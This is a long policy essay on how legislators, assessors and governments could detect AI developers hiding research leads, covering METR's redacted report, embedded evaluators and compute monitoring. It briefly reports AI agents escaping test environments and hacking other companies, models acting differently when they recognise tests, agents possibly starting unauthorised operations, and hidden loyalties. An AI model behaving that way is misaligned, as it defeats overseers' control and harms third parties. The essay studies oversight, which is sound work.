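Testing agreements are the most ordinary way for security agencies to be told about new models when legislatures are not. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American government's AI testers access to new models before and after release, and Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. The testers see dangers early, and the company gets free help from people who know about classified threats. The company can also mention the agreement whenever someone proposes compulsory rules. Because the access is voluntary, testers have a reason not to annoy the company by saying too much.

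Classified contracts hide more than ordinary company secrecy does. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but a developer's work for the military can be secret. The military gets tools that adversaries lack, and the company gets income and the protection of secrecy law. Employees who describe a classified project to the wrong person risk prison, a harsher penalty than the dismissal they risk by describing ordinary company research to a legislator.

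A developer may also find something so dangerous that it reports the discovery directly to the agency best able to deal with it. Few people would object, so an emergency briefing is the easiest kind of secret to justify.

### Parliament asks for METR's evidence

In Britain, a parliamentary committee has tried to see what a developer showed its chosen assessor. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held a hearing on AI safety on 13 October 2026. It questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the AI Security Institute and senior officials. The next day, the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said officials had admitted that the government had still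 not decided how or when it would act.

Three weeks later METR published its assessment of Anthropic with much of the evidence redacted. On 27 November Byrne wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that Byrne asked for the complete text, or the redacted material in another form, and for the basis of each redaction, and gave her a week to respond.

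White replied on 4 December, the day of the deadline, and refused to provide either the unredacted report or the omitted information. She gave one reason for all the cuts, that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. She called METR's findings serious and pointed out that Amodei had proposed laws that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A regulator could hardly enforce such a limit without the kind of measurements that Anthropic would not show Parliament.

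Byrne (2026) answered the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but said this did not rule out "confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also told White that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

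Byrne's second request is harder to refuse, because Anthropic's stated worry is about rival developers, not committees of MPs. Anthropic could reply that a committee may leak or deliberately publish what it is given. In 2018 another Commons committee made an American businessman visiting London hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and published many of them soon afterwards. Byrne also has little leverage. A committee can order someone to produce papers, but the Commons has not fined anyone for defying it since the seventeenth century, and Anthropic is an American company.

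If Anthropic sends the copy, a few MPs will know what METR saw but will not be free to repeat it. They would still be better able to judge whether Britain needs a new law.

### What Britain's testers have seen

The AI Security Institute can test models that MPs never see, but only if companies let it. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1 before launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a company had done this with a major model, and Anthropic did not explain why. Later that month *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described fears in Britain that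 only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

On 3 December a Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, told an MP that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He did not name any models, so his answer could be true even if companies had withheld some. In January an MP asked which developers had given the institute early access, and another minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

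The committee even had trouble meeting the institute. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a September letter to the institute's director, that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting.

Anthropic and METR's assessors have read the full METR report. Neither Anthropic nor ministers have said whether the institute has read it. White's letter describes the company's work with the institute as work on the safety and security of models, which is a different subject from the speed of research. A tester who finds that one model is good at AI research still cannot tell how fast the company's research is moving, because that also depends on the company's computing power, its staff and any models the tester has not seen.

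### The secret about encryption

The clearest recent case of security agencies learning something months before the public involves encryption. Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. Quantum computers could eventually solve some of these problems, so governments have approved post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

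On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-breaking agency, and two other government bodies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They did not say what the discoveries were. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new encryption standards at once.

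Many people assumed that the warning was about a paper Anthropic had published two days earlier, which described a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards themselves. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery behind the warning was new, valid and unrelated to that paper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

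Anthropic and OpenAI answered them on 5 December in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). It said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", had promptly told the American government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. So AI was involved, though the statement does not make clear how much of the work the models did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that both companies credit the models and that neither will publish its methods, so outsiders cannot check this.

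A day later, VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the conversations had begun in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name his sources, but the companies had already confirmed the discoveries and the government talks.

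Keeping the methods secret made sense because foreign governments are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a published method would help them. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. But this is a much weaker reason for keeping the existence of the problem from Congress, which could have heard about it in a closed session.

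Secrecy also left the public less informed about how urgent the switch was. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses best, now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while Britain's timetable still gives the most important systems until the end of 2030. Technology companies can change their systems more easily than hospitals or power stations, so the gap does not prove that the official date is too late. Investors had to guess, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared that week.

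VandeHei names no member of Congress who knew about the discoveries before December. Some may have known, because the NSA reports to committees that meet in secret. During those months, other members were drafting bills that would let the government block dangerous models. According to VandeHei, the administration was already holding some back. If the drafters did not know this, they were designing a power without seeing how officials already used it. The administration had also refused to publish its AI security framework. Semafor reports that groups on the left and right asked for its release in September.

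The case is also relevant to how long a developer could hide a research lead. Staff at two or three companies and at least two agencies kept the discoveries out of the news for months. But they were protecting the public from attackers, so they had less reason to leak than people who thought their employer was abusing its power would have.

### What the government has to tell Congress

Under the National Security Act, the president must keep the intelligence committees of the House and Senate "fully and currently informed" of the government's intelligence activities. The committees can also ask the agencies for material about them. In exceptional cases, the president can limit notice of covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, to eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He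 must still give the other committee members a general description and, within 180 days, reconsider the limit.

The Pentagon has a similar arrangement for its most secret programmes. It normally reports on them to the committees that oversee defence, but the defence secretary can restrict the most sensitive details to each committee's chair and senior minority member.

Limited notice predates these laws. In February 1944 the war secretary, Henry Stimson, told three House leaders about the atomic bomb because the Manhattan Project needed more money. The year before, he had persuaded Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, not to look into one of the project's plants. Kokotajlo points out that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did.

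A few informed members of Congress can question officials and object in private, but they cannot build a majority among colleagues who do not know the secret. An intelligence committee can vote to make something public, but if the president objects, the full chamber must decide. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for revealing a secret in a congressional debate, but their chamber can still punish them.

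The reporting duties in the intelligence laws fall on the government, so they do not oblige a private company to tell Congress how fast its research is going. If the NSA tests a company's model, the intelligence committees could reasonably expect to hear about it. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff would have no duty under those laws to tell anyone in Congress if they learned that a developer was working at five times the ordinary pace. The procedure for notifying only eight congressional leaders is an even worse fit, because it applies to covert action abroad rather than accelerated research in California.

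A congressional committee can subpoena documents directly from a private business on any subject on which Congress could pass a law, and the business has no right to withhold them as trade secrets. A committee could therefore demand METR's unredacted report from Anthropic or from METR itself. But the majority party controls subpoenas. In August 2026 House Democrats, then in the minority, could only write letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, counts 29 signatures on one letter and 22 on the other.

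Enforcing a congressional subpoena is slow, and part of the process depends on the president. Refusing a subpoena can be a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, which is a serious weakness if the president is also keeping the company's secret. The Senate can instead sue a private company. It did so after a subcommittee subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, in October 2015, and it won a court order ten months after the subpoena.

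A committee also has to know what to ask for. Byrne could ask for METR's missing evidence only because METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that evidence was missing.

### Should there be one project?

Some people want the state and the developers to work together far more closely, by merging American and allied AGI work into a single project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that summer in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the government would end up running such a project, and that it should.

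His case rests mainly on security. He thinks a start-up cannot protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that stolen models would destroy the lead that gives America time to be careful. He would also rather see superintelligence under a government with a constitution, courts and a military chain of command than under a chief executive. The encryption case gives the security argument some support, because officials feared that China would steal the companies' work and, as VandeHei notes, the companies are responsible for their own security.

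Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers how merging Western AGI companies into one project would affect racing, theft and the concentration of power. A merger would end most of the racing between the companies, though regulation could prevent some of it without a merger. Competition also has safety benefits, because rivals examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible.

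The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the computing power could extend America's lead and let the country slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or try to slow America by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. Bureaucracy could undo some of the project's gain in speed. And if politicians had justified the project by the need to beat China, they would find it harder to pause.

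A single project would have fewer security systems for thieves to attack and more government help protecting them. It would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might start earlier and try harder. Some weak points, such as staff and buildings, grow with a project's size. The government could instead give several companies the same help or require them to meet the same standard.

Forethought's strongest objection is that a single project would concentrate power. A secret loyalty in its models would be harder to find with no Western rival to check them. The project would also have no commercial need to sell its best models, which would leave everyone else with weaker ones. It would be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be, because his attention is limited.

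Careful design could reduce these dangers. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and barring the project from political lobbying or investing in the media. But a government can reverse such policies, whereas competition forces a company to sell good products to survive. Forethought also asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain and presents the analysis as a rough research note.

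The disagreement is mostly about which institution can be trusted to restrain itself. Aschenbrenner relies on constitutional checks, but they work only if legislators and judges know what the project is doing, and few of them would if it were built around security. But a government project needs public money, which Congress has to approve, while a developer funded by investors and customers does not. House leaders learned about the atomic bomb because the project needed that approval.

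## Can oversight work when the developer gains from hiding?

A developer that needs no public money can keep a lead from legislators for as long as secrecy pays. Whether it pays depends on *V*, what keeping the lead secret is worth to the company, *q*, the chance that someone detects it, and *F*, the penalty if they do. A developer that cares only about gain hides its lead when

*V* > *q* × *F*

No real developer cares only about gain, but the condition shows what the law could achieve if a company's goodwill ran out.

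*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at roughly $1 trillion. If a few months of hidden lead add 1% to the value of a company that size, *V* is $10 billion. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and the EU caps it at $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty, SB 53 | Expected penalty, EU | Penalty needed to cancel the gain |
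|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $150 million | $100 billion |
| 50% | $500,000 | $750 million | $20 billion |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.5 billion | $10 billion |

If California hired enough inspectors to raise the chance of detection from 10% to 100%, the expected penalty would rise by $900,000, which is less than a hundredth of 1% of the gain. The developer would have to commit 10,000 violations for the maximum fines to reach $10 billion. The European fine is closer to the gain but still smaller, even when detection is certain. The figures in both columns also apply only if hiding a research speed-up breaks a rule, which is doubtful in Europe and unlikely in California.

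Losing the secret when caught does not deter a developer from hiding its lead, because disclosing everything on the first day would also have given up the value of secrecy. A developer that is certain to be caught halfway through still keeps about $5 billion and pays a $1 million fine. Detection therefore deters hiding only if it comes almost at once or brings a much larger penalty. Earlier detection is still valuable, because it gives rivals and governments more time to respond.

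Besides fining a company, a government could stop it from selling anything for a period. A one-month ban would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue about $4 billion in sales. Prison might deter more, because it punishes the executive who chose to hide the lead, while shareholders pay a fine. Executives can already go to prison for lying to investors, but usually not for keeping quiet about research speed.

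This assumes that the state can still collect the penalty. If *e* is the chance that it can, the developer hides when *V* > *q* × *e* × *F*. A growing lead raises *V* and lowers *e*. Once the lead is decisive, *e* is close to zero by definition, and no legal penalty can deter hiding. Oversight has to find the lead before then, and the proposed designs differ mainly in how much they rely on the developer for evidence.

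### Reports that developers write themselves

In the simplest design, the developer writes its own risk report. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the law require such reports regularly, in addition to the test results and safety frameworks that California and New York already require. The developer chooses the evidence and decides what to remove.

A developer determined to hide its progress would hardly need to lie. It could choose its words, as Anthropic did in August when it wrote that its speed-up was not yet a factor of 2. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July, and a developer could also time each report to be finished just before its next important model.

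Even a sincere report can be hard to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She worries that talk of "auditing" is ahead of the science. A developer takes little risk in publishing a misleading figure if nobody has agreed what counts as misleading.

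### Outsiders who review the company's case

A company can let an outside reviewer read the full report and comment on it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk in 2025, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. One of METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to discover that its staff had misunderstood each other about whether a training method might make its models' reasoning harder to monitor.

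Anthropic had still chosen the case that METR reviewed. METR wrote at the time that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". Such a developer could hand over genuine documents about one project and never mention another, put forward only employees who did not know about the secret work, or pick a reviewer likely to be lenient.

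For the 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria, including their scope. This guards against a company redacting whatever is embarrassing, but it doesn't address evidence that was never in the report.

In February and March 2026 METR tried a more independent approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable in-house models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about the pace of progress. METR wrote the public report itself, and the companies had no right to approve it. METR assessed whole companies on a schedule, regardless of planned releases, so in principle the assessment could cover a model that nobody planned to sell. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could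 plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

METR also explained why the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave without a public announcement until it approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR disclosed these changes only where it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities.

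METR had private information about the pace of progress at four leading developers and deliberately did not show who was ahead. That is understandable, because companies would be less willing to take part in a public ranking, but the comparison is the most important result for anyone worried about a hidden lead.

### Evaluators who work inside

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for using them. First, tests just before a release come too late to catch the dangers of in-house use, as METR had already argued in January 2025. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model cannot reveal those procedures. Third, models increasingly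 recognise tests and may behave differently during them. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if companies took its advice, but the argument about timing holds regardless.

In September 2026, Amodei promised evaluators who would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. He called embedding them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work, that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluators, and that the company was in early talks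 with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools.

Embedded evaluators can find evidence that the developer did not choose to show them, which is an advance over reviewing a report. They might notice an unfamiliar model name in a log, or overhear that a training run finished early.

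But evaluators with the same access as employees can see only what employees can see. If a developer moved its fastest research into a closed group, as Kokotajlo expects, most of its staff would know nothing about it, and neither would six evaluators with the same permissions. The developer could run the secret project on separate systems, leaving the evaluators to study real but slightly outdated work. Because the evaluators use company equipment, the developer could see which files they opened and infer what they suspected. Evaluators would also overhear less if AI systems did most of the work, because fewer people would be discussing it.

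To counter this, evaluators would need more access than most employees have, including a complete list of models, training runs and computing jobs, and the right to inspect any of them. They would also need enough staff to use that access. Gyges notes that METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's assessment of research speed alone took eleven weeks.

### METR's terms

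Under the general terms METR set out in October 2026, as in the Anthropic assessment, the developer can remove non-public information and METR can disclose the removal. METR also needs the developer's approval to interview staff, and it accepts no payment.

Boero (2026) reports in the French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the evaluators can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. In November, METR could publish its judgement of Anthropic's speed but not much of the evidence behind it. Had METR said instead that one developer was a year ahead of everyone else, the company could have disputed that judgement, and the evidence needed to settle the argument might have stayed secret.

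An assessor's right to disclose redactions is useful, as the British committee's letters to Anthropic showed, but it covers only evidence the assessor has seen. A company that controls interviews can keep the assessor from talking to the person who knows the relevant facts, and the published report would then contain no redaction to disclose.

METR (2026) also tells its own staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. For example, they should not say that a particular company "has nothing that comes close" to some capability, unless METR makes the statement officially. Some such rule is necessary, because companies would not share secrets with assessors who gossiped about them. But it means that an assessor who discovered a large hidden lead could properly tell the public only through METR's official publications, where the developer has its right to redact. The terms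 could make an exception for findings that the public or a government urgently needs to know.

### How independent is METR?

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

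METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by frontier developers' staff, but it accepts a significant amount of free model use, which it would otherwise have to buy. Gyges also links METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR grew out of. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

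None of this shows that METR has ever changed a finding to please a developer, and it has publicly criticised both Anthropic's evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's wording in August. Unlike accounting firms, which take fees from the companies they audit, METR takes none from the developers it evaluates. Its supporters include some with no obvious interest in protecting Anthropic, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has a contract to advise the European AI Office.

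Anthropic's own standard makes METR's free model use harder to dismiss. Under that standard, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR uses the free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. If Anthropic withdrew them, METR could presumably buy access, but the cost would matter to a charity.

The best evidence for Gyges's conclusion comes from METR's account of its pilot. METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls. Even an honest assessor with no friends at the company would face this problem, because a company that disliked a report could decline to take part in the next exercise. Unlike stricter rules about friendships and funding, a legal right of access would prevent this.

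A better-known objection is that the developer chooses its own assessor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI riskier, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic chose METR, wrote its own criteria for independence, and can choose someone else next year. All of this would be true even if METR's staff knew no one in the industry.

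### What Apollo Research recommends

Apollo's 2025 report on internal deployment recommended that developers extend their safety policies to cover in-house models, including tests for deceptive behaviour and controls to contain it. It also recommended that developers write rules on which people and AI systems may use a model internally and for what purpose, and set up an oversight board to approve such uses. Under its proposals, developers would also share information about their in-house models with selected government bodies and agree emergency plans with governments.

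These measures suit a well-meaning company that might make mistakes. A chief executive who wanted to hide the company's lead could appoint the oversight board and write the rules. Sharing information with governments is the only measure that would involve anyone outside the company, and the company would supply that information.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is stricter. The developer states a specific safety claim, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute it from inside the company and publishes the result. For example, a single unmonitored agent would refute the claim "We monitor all our in-house agents." Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

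Checking specific claims partly answers Cotra's complaint that companies don't make verifiable claims, but it works badly for research speed. A developer could claim that its speed-up was below 2x, and METR's experience suggests that nobody could refute this, because the estimate depends heavily on the method. A developer could also hide its speed by making no claim about it. Apollo wrote its principles for AI models that secretly work against their developers, so they fit a secretive developer less well. Evaluators could adapt them by requiring every company to make the same list of claims, including one about its fastest unreleased model.

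### Government evaluators

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the state and a bank cannot send them away. In the United States, obstructing a bank examination is also a crime. If a company refuses to give METR a document, METR can at most mention the refusal.

Government testers of AI are currently more like METR than like bank supervisors. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the British AI Security Institute wrote before it took its present name, described a safety evaluation team that was among the largest in the world and joint testing with the institute's American counterpart. So a government can hire capable people. But the companies decide which models to hand over and when, as the reports about Mythos 5.1 showed. A determined developer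 could submit the model it intended to sell and keep back a stronger one. Officials then decide how much of what they learn reaches the public.

A law could give officials the right to inspect everything, as the SAFE AI Act would by placing government evaluators inside companies. This would remove the developer's control over the evidence and allow much heavier penalties for hiding it. The government would also learn of any secret lead, and it might prefer to share that lead rather than end it.

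*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a system of outside auditors, drawing partly on industries with longer experience of auditing, so that safety would not depend entirely on governments having enough technical expertise and staff. Private auditors would be harder for a company or a president to control if they had a legal right of access and reported to both a regulator and a legislative committee. Someone other than the developer would still need to appoint them.

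### Watching the computing power

Every other design relies on people or documents inside the company, but records of computing power can come from outside it. Chip makers know what they have sold, and a cloud provider knows which of its machines a customer used and for how long. A regulator could collect these records without asking the developer, and the developer could not redact them.

The records would show some activities more clearly than others. Training a large model uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, while answering customers' questions involves many short, separate jobs. AI systems working through a research problem would look much like customer use, and a developer could run them through a subsidiary that appeared to be a large client. Experiments would be harder to disguise because they are small training runs. Monitoring would therefore work best if faster research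 requires many more experiments, but whether it does is still disputed.

Some of the companies that hold the records would also profit from a developer's lead. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic and supply its computing power, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. A developer that built its own data centres would hold the records itself, and a regulator would then need inspectors or meters that the company could not alter.

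### Amodei's principles

In November Amodei proposed that a federal law include at least risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. This answers part of Karpf's objection, because such a law would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, and a company could no longer dismiss its evaluators at will.

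However, a speed limit would give companies a new reason to hide how fast their research is moving. At present, a developer that admits its research has tripled in speed may get some bad publicity, but under a limit it would also have to slow down. The limit would therefore need much stronger inspection and larger penalties than a disclosure rule does, and a better measure of speed than the one METR had.

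Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's position would leave states more freedom than the draft that leaked in October. Lawsuits do little about a hidden lead, though, because nobody can sue over an injury that has not happened yet.

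### Would voluntary access last?

Developers have given evaluators access though no law required it. Four companies joined METR's pilot and gave it their best in-house models. Anthropic then went further, and its September commitment came before the White House Accord. A company trying to hide its speed would be unlikely to let METR measure it. This is good evidence that these companies do not currently behave like the purely selfish developer in the condition above.

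It is weaker evidence about what they would do later, because they would have less reason to be open as AI takes over the research. In the condition, *V* is still modest and would grow, so the arrangement would be under the most strain when the public needed it most. A new chief executive might also see the bargain differently.

A contract could have evaluators publish a monthly statement that they still had full access. A missing statement would raise an alarm even if the company had forbidden them to explain, so the company could no longer withdraw silently, as METR's pilot allowed. This would expose a developer that expelled its evaluators, but not one that kept them and moved the important work elsewhere. Detecting that would take computing records from outside the company, inspectors with a legal right to enter any of its sites, or an employee willing to talk. Lawmakers would have to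 arrange the records and inspections while the developer still needed their goodwill.

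## Would forcing developers to release or share their models help?

Outsiders could learn from inspectors and computing records that a developer had pulled ahead, but only the developer could use the model that gave it the lead. Capability sharing means giving outsiders access to the developer's most capable models, so that the advantage is no longer exclusive. Another proposal is to make developers wait before using a new model to build the next one, and some proposals combine this delay with sharing.

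### Forethought's case for sharing

A small group can outwit everyone else only while its AI is much better than theirs. Forethought argues in its report on coups that legislators, rival companies and auditors could keep one another in check if they had equally good systems.

Publishing everything would do most to end exclusive access, but terrorists and hostile states would then have the most dangerous abilities too. Forethought therefore weighs the risk of a coup against the risk of such abilities spreading, and it strongly opposes letting one actor alone have them. Letting nobody have them can fail in the same way, because anyone who got round the guardrails would be the only person with access. Its answer varies with the ability:

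| Ability | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons design | Very few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work | Wide access would be dangerous in itself |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others | Defenders need time to repair flaws, and several parties should watch that they do repair them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and its auditors | Nobody could then build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to find |
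| Strategy and planning | Ideally the public; otherwise staff, directors, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments | Wide use is mostly beneficial and stops one side gaining an overwhelming advantage |

A determined leader could cancel these arrangements. Forethought replies that many people who might seize power would do so only if the chance came to them, as it did for Dr Reeves in its scenario. Cancelling access would also annoy the powerful people who had been using it and warn them that something had changed. This is a reasonable argument about opportunists, but the arrangements would offer less protection against someone who has already decided to seize power and is strong enough to ignore complaints.

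### From government access to open weights

The narrowest design gives several branches of government access to the models. The president would no longer be the only official with the best AI adviser, and members of Congress could try a model instead of relying on a briefing. But the company would still run the model on its own computers, where it could read every question and perhaps give officials a slightly worse version than its executives use.

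Giving rival developers access to a model would reduce its developer's lead. Rivals could use the model in their own work, learn from its answers and search it for secret loyalties, which few legislators' staff would know how to do. Anthropic partly did this when it included Google among the first partners for Mythos Preview. Forcing developers to share only with rivals would leave power with a handful of companies instead of one. That would make a coup by a single chief executive harder, but the public would still have weaker models, and the companies might prefer to keep it that way.

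Access to a model would let auditors, academics and journalists test how good it was, making it harder for the developer to pass off a powerful model as an ordinary one. These outsiders could still do little with the model, since a university with a few accounts cannot match a developer's AI workforce. Lamerton and Roger's experiments showed that access to a model is also not enough to find a hidden loyalty.

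If every paying customer could use the model, the developer would lose exclusive access to most of the model's abilities. But it would still have sole access to the "helpful-only" version, which refuses nothing, and it could set the price and cut off any customer it disliked.

The broadest form of release is open weights, in which the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough chips could then run the model, remove its filters and retrain it, and the developer could never withdraw it. The developer would still have its training methods, its data and whatever it built next.

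### The computing power that sharing leaves alone

The developer keeps its chips under all these designs. Suppose it uses 70% of its computing power itself, roughly what the leaked investors' letter estimated for Anthropic, and its largest customer buys 3% of the total. Both use the same model, but the developer has about 23 times as much computing power to run it on. If a power grab depends on millions of AI workers, that difference could matter more than a few months' lead in model quality.

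Several forecasters at the AI Futures Project would therefore regulate how companies use their chips. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest requiring companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose regularly how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share it devotes to making its models more capable from 64% to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%.

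Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would also give outsiders more use of the models, which no rule about release dates can guarantee.

### Patel's 90-day rule

Patel's proposal, published on 2 December 2026, amended one that Amodei had made two days earlier. It would bar a developer from using a model to help build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. The developer could take as long as it needed to make a model safe and would never have to release it, but until the model was released, the developer would have to do its research with older models that were already public. A week earlier, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* had proposed a simpler version, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal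 research.

Patel claims that a rule like his would help developers improve alignment by trial and error, alert the public and governments, prevent an extreme concentration of power inside the leading company, and make the race between companies less intense.

The case for requiring developers to release a model before using it to build the next one is that millions of users find faults that a company's testers miss, and they could find them before work on the successor began. Voters and officials would also see each advance before the next one built on it. The leading company could no longer use a private model to build a better private model, and its rivals would know roughly how advanced its models were instead of assuming it was further ahead.

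The rule also avoids a problem that has affected every attempt at disclosure. METR had to publish its estimate of Anthropic's speed without most of the evidence, but anyone can test a model that is on sale. Brinton used METR's chart to compare Anthropic's in-house and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026, and found that the in-house models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on the company's index. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, that is more than four months of progress. Under either rule, Anthropic could still have had those better models, but it could not have used them for research.

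Patel's rule covers only the building of successors, so a developer could still keep a model off the market and use it for other work, such as trading shares, planning a lobbying campaign or looking for flaws in other people's software. The rule limits how fast a hidden lead can grow but does much less to restrict how the developer uses that lead.

### Waiting without releasing

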